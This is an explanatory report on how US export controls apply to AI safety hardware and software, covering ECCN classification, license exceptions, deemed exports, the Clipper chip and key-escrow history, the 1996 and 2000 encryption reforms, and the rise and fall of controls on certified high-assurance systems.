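# Do Export Controls Cover AI Safety Hardware and Software?

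## How export control lists decide what needs a license

Export controls are laws that let a government require a license before anyone sends goods, software or know-how abroad. In the United States they began with arms and spread to commercial goods during the Second World War (Cremean, 2025, *AI Export Controls*). They now cover a wide range of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, such as lasers, machine tools, certain chemicals, fast chips and strong encryption.

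Export controls can apply to AI safety tools because many of them encrypt data, sit on restricted chips or contain knowledge about weapons. Several of these tools are hardware features. A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor whose code and data the rest of the machine cannot read, so a company can run a valuable AI model there without exposing it. Attestation is a signed statement from a chip that identifies the chip and the software it is running, which lets an outsider check a distant machine. Tamper-resistant casings make a device hard to open or alter, or make interference visible. A location check estimates where a chip is, for instance by timing its replies to servers at known places. Engineers call such functions hardware-enabled mechanisms when designers build them into an AI chip or server to report on, verify or limit its use.

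Others are mostly software. Security testers attack a system to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. Model evaluations measure what an AI model can do, including whether it could help someone build a weapon. Monitoring software scans a model's inputs, outputs and actions for signs of misuse or misbehavior.

### Weapons lists and dual-use lists

Governments keep separate lists for weapons and for dual-use goods. Items on a weapons list are called munitions items and face stricter controls. Much of both lists comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that agrees on common lists. It replaced COCOM, a Cold War committee of 17 countries that disbanded in March 1994, according to the definitions in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 772*.

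The Wassenaar Arrangement issues no licenses, so each member writes the agreed entries into its own law. This takes time. Decisions from the December 2022 plenary meeting reached the US list in October 2023, through a rule of the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023). Members can also control items that the group has not agreed on. According to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*, the European Union's 2025 list includes controls that EU member states endorsed but the multilateral groups could not agree on unanimously. China is not a member, but the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department uses the shared numbering and lists information-security equipment under 5A002, the same code that American exporters use.

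In the United States, different departments manage the two lists. The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 puts weapons exports under the State Department, which administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) and their US Munitions List. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 puts dual-use exports under the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and their Commerce Control List.

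An exporter starts with the weapons list. If any paragraph of the US Munitions List describes the item, ITAR governs it and there is no need to consult the Commerce list at all, under the order of review in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 774*. For security products this matters mainly at the military end. In its encryption guidance the Bureau of Industry and Security points to munitions categories for software, technical data and other items specially designed for military or intelligence applications. An enclave built for an intelligence agency may belong there, while one in a commercial server normally goes to Commerce. (The line is less clean than it sounds, since the Commerce list has its own block of munitions entries, the "600 series", which includes items that used to be on the State Department's list.)

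### Reading a classification number

Each entry on the Commerce list has an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. The first digit gives the category, from 0 for nuclear materials to 9 for propulsion and space vehicles. Category 5 covers telecommunications and information security. The letter gives the product group: A for equipment, B for test and production equipment, C for materials, D for software and E for technology. The last three digits identify the entry. The main encryption entries differ only in the letter.

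| ECCN | Product group | What the entry covers, in outline |
|---|---|---|
| 5A002 | Equipment | Hardware that uses encryption to keep data secret, above a set key length |
| 5B002 | Test and production equipment | Equipment for developing or making listed security products, and measuring equipment for checking their security functions |
| 5D002 | Software | Programs with equivalent functions, and some software for developing, making or using the hardware |
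| 5E002 | Technology | Know-how for developing, producing or using the listed equipment and software |

"Technology" here means only the information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, whether it is in a blueprint, a formula or a conversation. A single product can therefore involve four classifications. For example, a chip with a secure enclave may fall under 5A002 (the Bureau of Industry and Security gives processor chips and cryptographic co-processors as examples), its firmware under 5D002, a purpose-built test bench under 5B002 and the engineers' design notes under 5E002. Selling the chip and sharing the notes are separate exports, and permission for one does not cover the other.

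All four entries come from Wassenaar. The United States adds some of its own, such as 5A992.c for mass-market encryption products. Anything under BIS's jurisdiction that no entry covers is classified as EAR99.

### A listed item may still need no license

Whether an item is on a control list is a separate question from whether a given export of it needs a license, and much confusion about export controls comes from treating them as the same.

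Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover nearly everything in the United States and nearly all US-origin items wherever they are. They also cover foreign-made items with more than a set share of controlled US content, usually 10 or 25 percent depending on the destination, and some items that foreign factories make with US technology. But an item "subject to the EAR" needs a license only if the regulations state a requirement for one. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 736*, that depends on the item's classification, its destination, the end user, the end use, and conduct such as financing a weapons project.

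Each listed item has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and the entry for that number gives the reasons for control. For 5B002, these are national security, anti-terrorism and encryption, which has a separate heading. The exporter checks each reason against the destination on a Country Chart. If the chart shows a license requirement, the exporter checks for a license exception, which is a standing permission to export a listed item without an individual license under set conditions.

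The main license exception for encryption is License Exception ENC. Exporters can use it to send most encryption products to most destinations, and the Bureau of Industry and Security states that no level of encryption is "unexportable" under it. Depending on the product, the exporter may have to submit a classification request, an annual self-classification report or a twice-yearly sales report, according to an earlier version of the bureau's guidance. So the maker of a listed safety tool may have to file paperwork and get some legal advice, but not need an individual license.

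The EAR contain ten general prohibitions, and apart from a few named cases, the ordinary license exceptions lift only three of them: those on listed items, on foreign goods with US parts, and on foreign goods made with US technology. The exceptions do not generally lift the prohibition on exports to forbidden end users and end uses, which is a catch-all control because it can apply to any item subject to the EAR, listed or not. A server with a secure enclave might go to a French university under the ENC exception, but it would need a license if the buyer were on the Entity List, BIS's register of restricted parties. An unlisted monitoring program could also need a license if the seller knew it was for a missile project that the rules cover.

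Some catch-all controls are narrower than the name implies. One US control on military end uses applies only to a named set of items, which CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 744* reproduces. Another rule requires US persons to get a license before knowingly supporting the development or production of chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world, even if nothing they supply is subject to the EAR. For someone who tests AI models for weapons knowledge, the client's identity and plans can therefore matter as much as the test's classification.

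### Exports inside the country

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's country, called a deemed export. Showing a colleague a drawing or having a conversation can count as a release if it reveals controlled information. BIS's *Deemed exports* explains that the rule does not apply to naturalized citizens or permanent residents. The rule also does not apply to object code, the machine-readable form of a program.

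BIS treats a release of technology to a foreign person as an export to the country of their most recent citizenship or permanent residency, whereas the State Department treats it as an export to every country where they hold or have held either status, according to JD Supra's *Hot Topics in International Trade*. If an engineer was born in Iran and later became a Canadian citizen, releasing dual-use technology to them is an export to Canada, while releasing munitions data is an export to both Canada and Iran.

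Part 734 has a separate rule for encryption code, which defines export as sending the code out of the country or transferring it to a foreign embassy or affiliate. Handing encryption source code to a foreign colleague in a California office is therefore not a deemed export, but explaining know-how controlled under 5E002 to the same colleague can be. The rule also treats posting controlled code on a website that foreigners can reach as an export, unless the poster takes adequate precautions. An AI safety team with members from several countries needs to know whether it is sharing code or know-how in its meetings.

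### "Specially designed" and "required"

Many entries also cover parts, software or equipment "specially designed" for the item they name, and technology "required" for it. Most hard software cases depend on these two phrases.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines "specially designed" in two steps. The first catches a wide range of items, and the second releases some of them. An item is caught if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the performance or function described in the control list entry (ECCN). A part, component, accessory, attachment or piece of software is also caught if it is for use in or with a listed item. BIS illustrates the properties test with a garage door opener. One ECCN controls devices specially designed to set off explosives electrically. A garage door opener also sends a coded signal that triggers something at a distance,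 but the entry does not cover it because short range and simple coding are not the properties that make a good detonator.

The releases then exclude some items, such as ordinary screws and wire, or a part equivalent to one already in production for an unlisted product. They also exclude software that its developer meant from the start for both listed and unlisted products, or for no particular product. When a release depends on the developer's intentions, documents from the time of development, such as marketing plans or contracts, must prove those intentions. A safety team that writes a monitoring add-on for many kinds of chip would therefore benefit from keeping its early design notes.

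The releases apply only to parts, components, accessories, attachments and software. A complete test instrument cannot use them, so it must pass the properties test to avoid control. A general-purpose oscilloscope should pass easily. A bench built solely to validate the security functions of a listed chip probably would not, and 5B002 would then cover it.

The term "required" similarly limits which technology and software a list controls, but more strictly. It covers only the portion that is peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled level. In BIS's example, a list controls a product that runs at 400 MHz or more. Production methods A, B and C together reach only 399 MHz, but adding D and E brings the product to 400. Only D and E are "required", even though the factory needs all five methods to make the product.

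That example includes a specific number, which is seldom available for AI models. In a 2026 analysis for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Kolja Brockmann applies the international versions of both tests to AI. Basic learning algorithms have so many applications that in most cases they would not be "required", even if the finished model were controlled. Training data comes closer to being "required" as people select and label it for a particular goal, and a trained model may come closer still. Brockmann also finds that some states interpret the tests more strictly than others. The same model could therefore need a license in one Wassenaar country but not in another, even if both agree on what it does. Brockmann suggests that states publish guidance.

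### Published information and open research

Published information is outside the EAR, so none of these tests apply to it. Unclassified technology and software count as "published" once someone has made them available to the public without restrictions on further distribution, for example in a library, at an open conference or on a public website. Submitting a manuscript to a journal also counts if the author intends the contents to become public on acceptance.

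Published software is generally not subject to the EAR, except for encryption software and files that let a machine produce a gun. Encryption software under 5D002 stays subject to the EAR after publication until its source code meets additional conditions. Being open source is therefore not enough to exempt safety tools that contain encryption.

A related exclusion covers fundamental research, meaning work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share, and on which they have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. The exclusion covers the results of the research, but not controlled technology that someone releases to the researchers for the work. A narrower exclusion applies to work on published technical standards, and since 2024 it has covered certain encryption software and know-how. A group drafting a public standard for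 attestation could benefit from it.

These exclusions favor openness, which creates a problem for some safety research. Once researchers decide to restrict a result, it loses the fundamental-research exclusion and becomes subject to the EAR. A laboratory that publishes a dangerous finding may be outside the regulations, while one that withholds it out of caution has the heavier legal burden of determining whether the finding is controlled and which foreign colleagues may see it. Losing the exclusion does not by itself create a license requirement, and a voluntary government review before publication need not forfeit the exclusion.

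### Safety as a purpose

The information-security part of the US list has no entry for AI safety tools, though one would fit most naturally there. Its entries classify items by what they do, regardless of whether they make AI safer.

A few provisions come close to controlling items for their protective purpose. 5B002 covers measuring equipment specially designed to "evaluate and validate" the security functions of listed products, according to the unofficial copy in *Classification Details*. This is assurance work, but whether the entry applies depends on the product being tested, whatever the tester's motives. 5A003 covers communications cable systems designed to detect secret intrusion, so their protective function is itself the reason they are listed. The 2001 version of the Export Administration Regulations' *Commerce Control List* also controlled products with security certified above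 a set grade.

The only provision of this kind that favors exporters is in the US-only software entry 5D992, which, according to *Classification Details*, does not control software "designed or modified to protect against malicious computer damage". The exclusion applies only to that entry, so a protective program that encrypts data may still fall under 5D002.

Catch-all controls can require a license for an unlisted item because of a harmful end use. But a listed item stays on the list even if its purpose is protective, outside narrow carve-outs like the one in 5D992.

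## The Clipper chip and encryption's move off the munitions list

Strong encryption stayed on the US Munitions List, alongside missiles and warships, until the end of 1996, although banks and software companies used it to protect ordinary data. Companies needed a State Department license to sell encrypted products abroad. For much of the 1990s, the government tried to ease export controls in exchange for a way to read encrypted traffic, first through the Clipper chip and later through promises from manufacturers.

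### What the munitions list covered

Cryptography was in Category XIII of the munitions list, "Auxiliary Military Equipment". In the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1992), paragraph (b)(1) covered cryptographic systems, circuits, components and software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information". The paragraph did not require a military design, and an item's intended use after export, military or civilian, was irrelevant under the regulations. An encrypted filing program for a foreign insurance company therefore needed the same kind of license as a cipher unit for a field radio. Manufacturers of listed items generally had to register with the State Department even if they never exported anything.

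Paragraph (b)(1) had nine exceptions. One exempted equipment limited to data authentication, which means calculating a short code to prove that nobody has altered a text, or checking who a user is. The equipment could encrypt only what the authentication required. Other exceptions covered password and PIN protection, cash machines, pay-television receivers, copy-protected software and antivirus programs. The list thus mostly controlled cryptography used to hide messages rather than to check them. The Bureau of Industry and Security draws a similar line today, leaving authentication and digital signatures out of its main encryption test. A chip that only signed statements about its own software would probably have qualified for the authentication exception even in 1992.

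The munitions list covered encryption software as well as hardware. The State Department ruled that a disk of source code related to *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook on sale to the public, was a defense article under XIII(b)(1). The department noted that each listing on the disk had its own file, which a user could easily compile into a working program. The ciphers ranged from DES, then the US government's standard, to the Enigma of the Second World War and the sixteenth-century Vigenère cipher.

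Consumer software had one way off the munitions list. Under a note in the July 1993 list (Federal Register, 1993), mass-market programs could transfer quickly to Commerce Department control if their encryption and key management met set criteria. In practice, this meant short keys, usually 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit DES key has 65,536 times as many.

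### How the Clipper chip worked

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that fitted between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls with DES. Officials feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. According to Matt Blaze, who was then a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly drew up an alternative and the government persuaded AT&T to switch to it (*Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, 2011).

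The alternative was the Clipper chip, which the government announced in April 1993 in the White House's *Public Encryption Management* (1993). The chip used Skipjack, a secret NSA cipher with an 80-bit key, inside a tamper-resistant casing that protected the design from reverse engineering. It also used key escrow, in which outside parties held copies of the keys so the government could obtain them.

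Each chip had a serial number, a unit key of its own and a family key that it shared with all compatible chips. Before a call, the chip sent a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF. The block contained the 32-bit serial number, the 80-bit session key for that call (encrypted with the unit key) and a 16-bit checksum for detecting errors or tampering. The chip then encrypted the whole block with the family key. To listen in, an agency would go through these steps:

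1. Obtain legal authorization, normally a court order, and record the encrypted call with its LEAF.
2. Decrypt the LEAF with the family key to find the chip's serial number.
3. Present the serial number and the authorization to two escrow agents, each of which held one share of the unit key.
4. Combine the two shares into the unit key, use it to decrypt the session key, and use the session key to decrypt the call.

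Neither agent could unlock a chip alone. The White House's *Statement of the Press Secretary* (1994) named the agents as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and a division of the Treasury Department.

Americans were free to use any other encryption at home, so the government relied on purchases and export rules to spread the chip. It agreed to buy a significant number of AT&T's Clipper phones, which sold for over $1,000 each. At first, the White House expected to grant export licenses case by case to US companies that wanted to protect their own communications abroad. The terms eased in February 1994, when *Encryption* (Harris, 1994), a statement by a deputy assistant secretary of state, announced that companies could export key-escrow products to most end users after an initial review.

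Blaze later recalled the offer as strong encryption that companies could export freely, which slightly overstates it. Harris announced no change in what the munitions list covered, so a Clipper phone was still a munitions item, but it was easier to license for export than an equally strong phone without escrow. This makes Clipper an early case of a government easing export terms for hardware because of a control function built into it.

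### The flaw Blaze found

The scheme depended on users sending a genuine LEAF, so a receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a LEAF that passed its checks. But the chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could verify only the checksum, not whether the serial number and the encrypted session key were real.

Blaze worked this out by experiment in 1994, using a plug-in card for personal computers that the NSA had given him. The card contained Capstone, a related chip with the same escrow functions. The chip rejected a valid LEAF if any single bit was changed, and it rejected a LEAF reused from an earlier session key. But the checksum was only 16 bits long, so a random block would pass about once in 65,536 tries. A user could have a chip test random blocks until one passed, then send that block with the message. The recipient's chip would accept it and decrypt the message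 normally, but an agency that intercepted the block would recover nothing useful from it.

Blaze published the result in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), after the *New York Times* had reported it on the front page. The weakness was in the messages that chips exchanged, and anyone could exploit it through the chip's ordinary interface. Blaze never opened the chip, so its tamper resistance had not failed.

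NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, the government's reply, made two fair points. The flaw did not expose users' messages to eavesdroppers, and the search took about 28 minutes, too long to wait before a phone call. The delay would matter less for email or stored files, which the card was meant for. NIST also argued that anyone trying to avoid a wiretap would find it simpler to use a device without escrow or to encrypt the message a second time. This argument played down the flaw, but it supported the critics' main objection to Clipper, that criminals had no reason to rely on it.

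In Blaze's view, key escrow would have failed even with a better checksum. The key database would have attracted spies and thieves. The chip also made encryption expensive just as software was making it nearly free. Buyers had alternatives too, and Walker (1994), an industry witness who opposed the scheme before Congress, pointed to the growing availability of encryption products from countries that exported them easily. Only AT&T ever built a full product around the escrow system.

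### The bargain of 1996

On October 1, 1996, the Clinton administration announced that it would move commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's dual-use list. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop key recovery, a looser form of escrow in which a trusted party could retrieve a key for its owner or for police with legal authority. Key recovery could run in software, and in some cases the trusted party could be part of the user's own organization.

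President Clinton gave three reasons for the transfer in the White House's *Encryption Export Policy* (1996): civilians increasingly used encryption to protect their privacy, the encryption market mattered to the US economy, and the Commerce Department could run the controls without harming national security. Encryption products designed or adapted for military use, including intelligence, would stay on the munitions list.

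Moving encryption off the munitions list changed which department controlled it more than how strictly it was controlled. The State Department's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996) stated that it "does not result in the decontrol of any of these items". In some ways encryption was controlled more strictly than other dual-use goods. Exporters of those goods could argue that a control was pointless because foreign firms already sold the same thing. Executive Order 13026, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996), removed any right to relief on that ground for encryption, because the government could not discuss the evidence without revealing secrets. The order also gave the Justice Department a vote in license reviews. Foreign products containing US encryption lost the exemption for products with little American content.

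The Commerce Department published the detailed terms in the Federal Register (1996) on December 30.

| Product | Export terms |
|---|---|
| Encryption with key recovery | License exception after one review, normally once the exporter had named an approved key recovery agent |
| 56-bit encryption without key recovery | License exception until the end of 1998, with renewal every six months if the company kept to its key recovery plan |
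| 40-bit mass-market software | Release from the special encryption controls after one review, in as little as seven days |
| Other encryption products | In general, case-by-case licensing, for which exporters were to allow 40 days |

The license exceptions in the table excluded seven countries, among them Iran and North Korea. For a 56-bit product, a company had to submit a business plan with milestones, and officials judged its good faith by factors such as how much research and marketing it did for key recovery. In the first seven months, 33 companies submitted plans, and the government approved 29 and rejected none. These figures show that companies were willing to make promises in return for export rights, but they are weaker evidence that customers wanted the products. Blaze recounts that the government had given up on key recovery by the end of the decade.

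### Source code as speech

Executive Order 13026 controlled encryption software as a product, because of what it can do, rather than as information. Officials applied this even to source code, the form that programmers read and write. Posting source code online could count as an export, as it still can under today's rules.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, was already challenging the earlier State Department rules in court. He argued that source code is speech and that the government was requiring a license to speak. After the transfer, he added the Commerce Department to the case. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*, the district court held in 1997 that the new rules were an invalid prior restraint, a restriction on speech before it takes place.

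The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals upheld that decision in May 1999 in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*. Its reasoning was fairly narrow. According to a summary by the Internet Library, the licensing scheme lacked the procedural safeguards that the Constitution requires for a restraint on speech. The three judges each wrote separately. Judge Bright joined the majority because programmers use source code to communicate with one another, but also found merit in the dissent.

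The appeals court agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the 1999 opinion, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The government then loosened its rules on open-source encryption, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back without ruling on the main question. Bernstein objected that even the new rules were too burdensome, and the litigation continued into 2003. Someone who publishes AI safety code today can borrow the withdrawn opinion's reasoning but can't rely on it as binding precedent.

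### The liberalization of 2000

By then the controls were also under pressure from Congress and the European Union. The U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 106-117* describes a 1999 bill that would have relaxed them significantly and forbidden mandatory key escrow. The European Union was making encryption exports easier among 23 countries, which threatened to put American companies at a disadvantage.

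The government relaxed its rules in January 2000 and again in October. *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), published by the Bureau of Export Administration (now the Bureau of Industry and Security), sets out the October changes. Exporters could now send nearly all encryption products to the EU and eight other countries, including Japan and Australia, as soon as they had submitted a classification request, without the previous 30-day wait. Government customers in those countries no longer needed separate treatment, and exporters did not have to promise key recovery.

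The bureau also released the compiled form of open-source encryption programs from its controls when developers gave them away. It dropped the review for consumer goods whose only controlled feature was short-range wireless encryption such as Bluetooth, and its examples included refrigerators and washing machines. Many exports to governments outside the favored countries still needed a license.

### What the controls achieved and what they cost

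In 1994 the White House wanted to preserve its ability to gather foreign intelligence, and it cited allies who feared that strong encryption would hinder their own police. The best case for the controls was that most traffic would stay readable if most software came with weak encryption, even if a careful spy could buy something better. Officials made a similar point about criminals, who knew that police could tap telephones and used them anyway. This also explains why Clinton could argue in 1996 that exports might do harm even where foreign firms sold comparable products.

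Outsiders can't easily judge how much intelligence the policy preserved, because the evidence is secret, but figures for police wiretaps are public. Blaze reports that in 2010, a decade after the liberalization, US authorities encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps, and that it never prevented them from recovering the evidence. Police had learned to get unencrypted data or keys from the computers at either end of a conversation. The figures suggest that the worst fears about police work had not come true by then. They do not cover foreign intelligence, and they predate the spread of encrypted messaging apps.

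The harms are easier to see. Export rules discouraged companies from building strong encryption into their products at all, just as engineers were developing the web's basic technology. Some companies maintained two versions of their products. Netscape sold its browser with 128-bit encryption in the United States and 40-bit encryption abroad. The government knew the export version was weak by its own standards, since the 80-bit key it had chosen for Clipper has about 1.1 trillion times as many possible values as a 40-bit key.

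The weak versions also outlasted the rules. Browsers and websites had to connect across borders, so engineers included "export-grade" options in the protocols for secure web connections, and many of these options remained in use long after 2000. In 2015 researchers published two attacks on them: FREAK, which worked against the RSA method of exchanging keys, and Logjam, which worked against the Diffie-Hellman method. In both, an attacker positioned between a browser and a website tricks them into using export-grade keys of 512 bits. That is short for a public key, and by 2015 researchers could break such keys, so the attacker could read or alter the connection. Americans were exposed as well, although the weak options had existed only for foreigners.

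### What is still a munitions item

Category XIII(b) still exists, but it is much narrower than it was in 1992. The table summarizes its five paragraphs and shows how each applies to a civilian AI chip with a secure enclave. It uses the July 2026 text from the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

| Paragraph | What it covers | Does a civilian AI security chip meet it? |
|---|---|---|
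| (b)(1) | Military or intelligence cryptographic systems, circuits, components and software that can keep information or information systems secret, including key management | No. It can keep information secret, but it is not a military or intelligence item |
| (b)(2) | Military or intelligence cryptographic items that can generate spreading or hopping codes for spread-spectrum systems | No |
| (b)(3) | Military or intelligence items for breaking codes | No |
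| (b)(4) | Military or intelligence items authorized to control access or transfer data between security domains, as listed on a national control list | No, unless it is a military or intelligence item with that authorization |
| (b)(5) | Ancillary equipment specially designed for any of the above | No, unless it supports one of those items |

XIII(b) covers only items that fit one of its five paragraphs. Its opening words mention "information assurance", which could easily describe attestation or a location check, but those words only introduce the paragraphs. An ordinary commercial chip with a secure enclave fits none of the five, so the exporter checks the Commerce list next.

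Whether Category XIII covers a chip built for a defense ministry depends mainly on the words "military or intelligence", which the category does not define. The 1996 version was more explicit, covering items "specifically designed, developed, configured, adapted or modified for military applications".

If the ministry buys the same chip as everyone else, the chip most likely stays on the Commerce list, because XIII(b) describes the item, not the customer. The catch-all rules on end users and end uses could still require a license. If the ministry commissions a version with its own cipher and key management for secret military traffic, (b)(1) very probably applies. Category XIII also controls the related technical data and defense services, so the designers could need State Department approval before discussing the work with the ministry's engineers.

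A chip with commercial encryption and one military addition, such as a stronger tamper-resistant casing, is harder to classify. The 1996 wording, "adapted or modified", would have favored placing it on the munitions list. The current text is more open to dispute. Under some entries in Category XII, which covers lasers and night vision, an item is not specially designed for a military user if its developer knew that civilians would use it too and has documents from the time to prove it. A chip company cannot rely on that rule for Category XIII, but it can ask the State Department for a formal ruling, called a commodity jurisdiction determination.

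Category XI, on military electronics, can also apply. It covers custom chips programmed for items on the munitions list, regardless of how many customers they have. It also covers parts that are classified or being developed with classified information, which could affect a safety team that uses classified threat reports to design an enclave.

Category XI also covers developmental electronic equipment that the US Defense Department funds under contracts dated July 1, 2015 or later. The entry does not apply if the equipment is in production, if the State Department has already ruled that it belongs under the Commerce rules, or if the contract identifies it as being developed for both civil and military applications. A company that takes Pentagon money to prototype an AI security chip should therefore try to get that last description into the contract. The wording would not help if the chip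 also met XIII(b), because these exclusions do not release items listed elsewhere on the munitions list.

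## When certified security was itself a controlled feature

The Commerce Department's dual-use list usually controls security products because they use encryption. At times between 1998 and 2016, it also controlled computer systems that did no encryption, because they met an unusually high standard of proven security. It also covered equipment for checking security functions and software for certifying security software. The entry on test equipment remains in force and can affect laboratories that check AI chips.

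### The 1998 entries

The December 1998 dual-use list had three entries on assurance, which means evidence that a security feature works as its maker claims. They appear in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Information Security*:

- 5.A.2.a.6 covered systems designed or modified to provide "certified or certifiable" multilevel security or user isolation above Class B2 of a US standard, the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, or an equivalent grade.
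- 5.B.2.b covered measuring equipment specially designed to evaluate and validate listed security functions.
- 5.D.2.c.2 covered software to certify programs that had, performed or simulated the functions of listed security equipment.

Multilevel security lets one computer hold data at several levels of secrecy and show each user only what their clearance allows. User isolation stops people who share a machine from reading or altering one another's data. A secure enclave in an AI chip provides similar isolation, but also protects data from whoever runs the machine.

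The US Defense Department published the criteria in the 1980s in a volume known as the Orange Book. The classes rose from D, for systems that met no higher standard, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. For Class B2, designers had to write a formal model of the security policy, apply secrecy labels throughout the system, and separate the code that enforced the policy from the rest. They also had to search for covert storage channels, in which one program leaks a secret to another, for example by filling a disk in an agreed pattern. The system had to give users a trusted path for logging in, so that no other program could pose as the login screen.

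The 1998 entry covered the classes above B2, which were B3 and A1. B3 required a security core small and simple enough for thorough analysis and testing. A1 added formal methods to show that the top-level design matched the policy model.

Because the control's wording included "certifiable," a maker could not avoid it by never applying for a certificate. The word also meant that some exporters had to guess what an evaluation would have found.

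### Why a state would restrict proof

The 1998 list gives no reasons for controlling these systems, but their military value is fairly clear. A defense ministry that can't trust a shared computer needs separate machines and networks for each level of secrecy. A trusted multilevel system lets the ministry combine them and is harder for foreign intelligence services to break into.

Proof that a system is secure is also valuable in itself. A buyer can see that a program encrypts a file, but cannot tell from a month of use whether it has a hidden flaw. Specialists need a long time to evaluate a system, and a foreign army that buys an evaluated one benefits from their work. If the army buys the test equipment instead, it can find and fix flaws in its own systems without relying on foreign evaluators.

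But banks and power companies want the same assurance, and the 1998 entry did not distinguish them from an army. Officials could make allowances for civilian buyers only when reviewing a license application.

### Removal, return and second removal

The entry for certified systems was on the US list in 2001 but was gone by September 2008. An archived copy of *Category 5* from that month marks 5A002.a.7 as "reserved", just before the entry on intrusion-detecting cables, where the Class B2 entry used to be. The Export Administration Regulations' *Category 5* (2008), dated October 14, has the same gap. Neither text gives a reason. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2008), a rule that took effect the same day, explains a dozen changes to 5A002 but doesn't mention this one. A likely reason is that an international scheme called the Common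 Criteria had replaced the Orange Book, so new products no longer received Orange Book grades.

The Bureau of Industry and Security restored the control in December 2009 through *Wassenaar Arrangement 2008 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2009), this time giving reasons. It said that armies, governments and businesses used highly secure systems, especially to connect or separate networks that held information of different sensitivity. Recent advances such as secure kernels, the small protected cores of operating systems, had made it "very easy" to build such products without military-grade components. Controls on military parts therefore no longer reliably restricted who could obtain these systems.

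The new entry required a license for every destination except Canada. The bureau's general policy was to approve applications unless there was a significant risk of diversion to Country Group D:1, a set of countries that raised national security concerns, including China and Russia. Even for those countries, it would generally approve items that it judged to be for civilian use.

In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Category 5* (2012), the entry covered non-cryptographic security systems and devices "evaluated to an assurance level exceeding class EAL-6" of the Common Criteria or an equivalent. These levels run from EAL-1 to EAL-7 and measure how thoroughly evaluators have checked a product, not how many protections it has. Only EAL-7, which requires a formally verified design, clearly exceeded EAL-6. The wording left room for argument about products that met EAL-6 plus a few of the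 extra requirements for EAL-7.

In the 2012 list, items under 5A002.a.7 were also ineligible for License Exception ENC, because ENC was open only to certain items under the special encryption controls, and those controls did not apply to this entry. The odd result was that an exporter could use ENC to send strong encryption to most of the world, but not to send a device that had passed the strictest evaluation and did no encryption.

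By 2016 the entry had narrowed to products that a national authority had evaluated and certified above EAL-6, whereas the 1998 text could control a system because of its design, even without a certificate. A company could now build the same system, have it certified only to EAL-6 and avoid the entry. That gave companies a reason to offer buyers less proof of the same security, which would be a poor incentive to build into any rule on AI hardware.

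In September 2016, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation, Removal of Foreign National Review Requirements* (2016) deleted the entry as "an obsolete certification", and nothing replaced it. The bureau did not elaborate or argue that trusted separation of secret networks had lost its military value.

### Evaluation equipment and certification software

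The other two entries stayed on the list throughout these changes. The table follows them from the 2008 texts to the current list.

| Date | Evaluation equipment, 5B002.b | Certification software, 5D002.c.2 | Stated reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| September and October 2008 | In substance as in 1998 | As in 1998 | No change to explain |
| December 2009, with the resulting text in the 2012 list | Reworded to name equipment under 5A002 and software under 5D002.a or 5D002.c | Same words, but narrower because of a change to the paragraph before it | To remove circular references |
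| September 2016 | Extended to equipment under two new entries, 5A003 and 5A004 | Not among the changes that the bureau described | None beyond the reorganization of the list |
| Current list | Still covered | No longer covered | Unclear |

In 2008, 5B002 covered equipment for developing other 5B002 equipment, and 5D002 covered software for developing other 5D002 software. These circular references were a problem because control could pass from a security product to the tool that tested it, then to the tool that made that tool, and so on. The 2009 rule cut most of these links. One result was that 5D002.c.2 no longer covered software for certifying programs that merely imitated test equipment.

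The 2016 extension of 5B002 to cover 5A003 and 5A004 changed little, because most of the items in those entries had previously been in 5A002 and equipment for testing them was already covered. Deleting the EAL-6 entry had a larger effect, because 5B002.b covers only equipment for testing listed products. Highly assured systems that used no encryption came off the list, and so did equipment built solely to validate them.

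The certification paragraph seems to have disappeared after the 2016 rule, and 5D002.c.2 now covers software with the functions of 5A003 equipment. The old paragraph was vague because "certify" was not one of the list's defined terms. Its removal may have freed less software than expected, because 5D002.a still covers software specially designed for the development or production of listed encryption products. The US definitions of "development" and "production" include testing prototypes and assuring quality, so a program that a chip company uses to check a prototype enclave could still need a license.

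### What 5A003 covers, and what it leaves out

The 2016 rewrite divided the information-security part of the list into three groups: products that use cryptography, products that protect information in other ways, and tools for defeating security. Entry 5A003 covers the second group and incorporated two controls that were already in the 1998 list.

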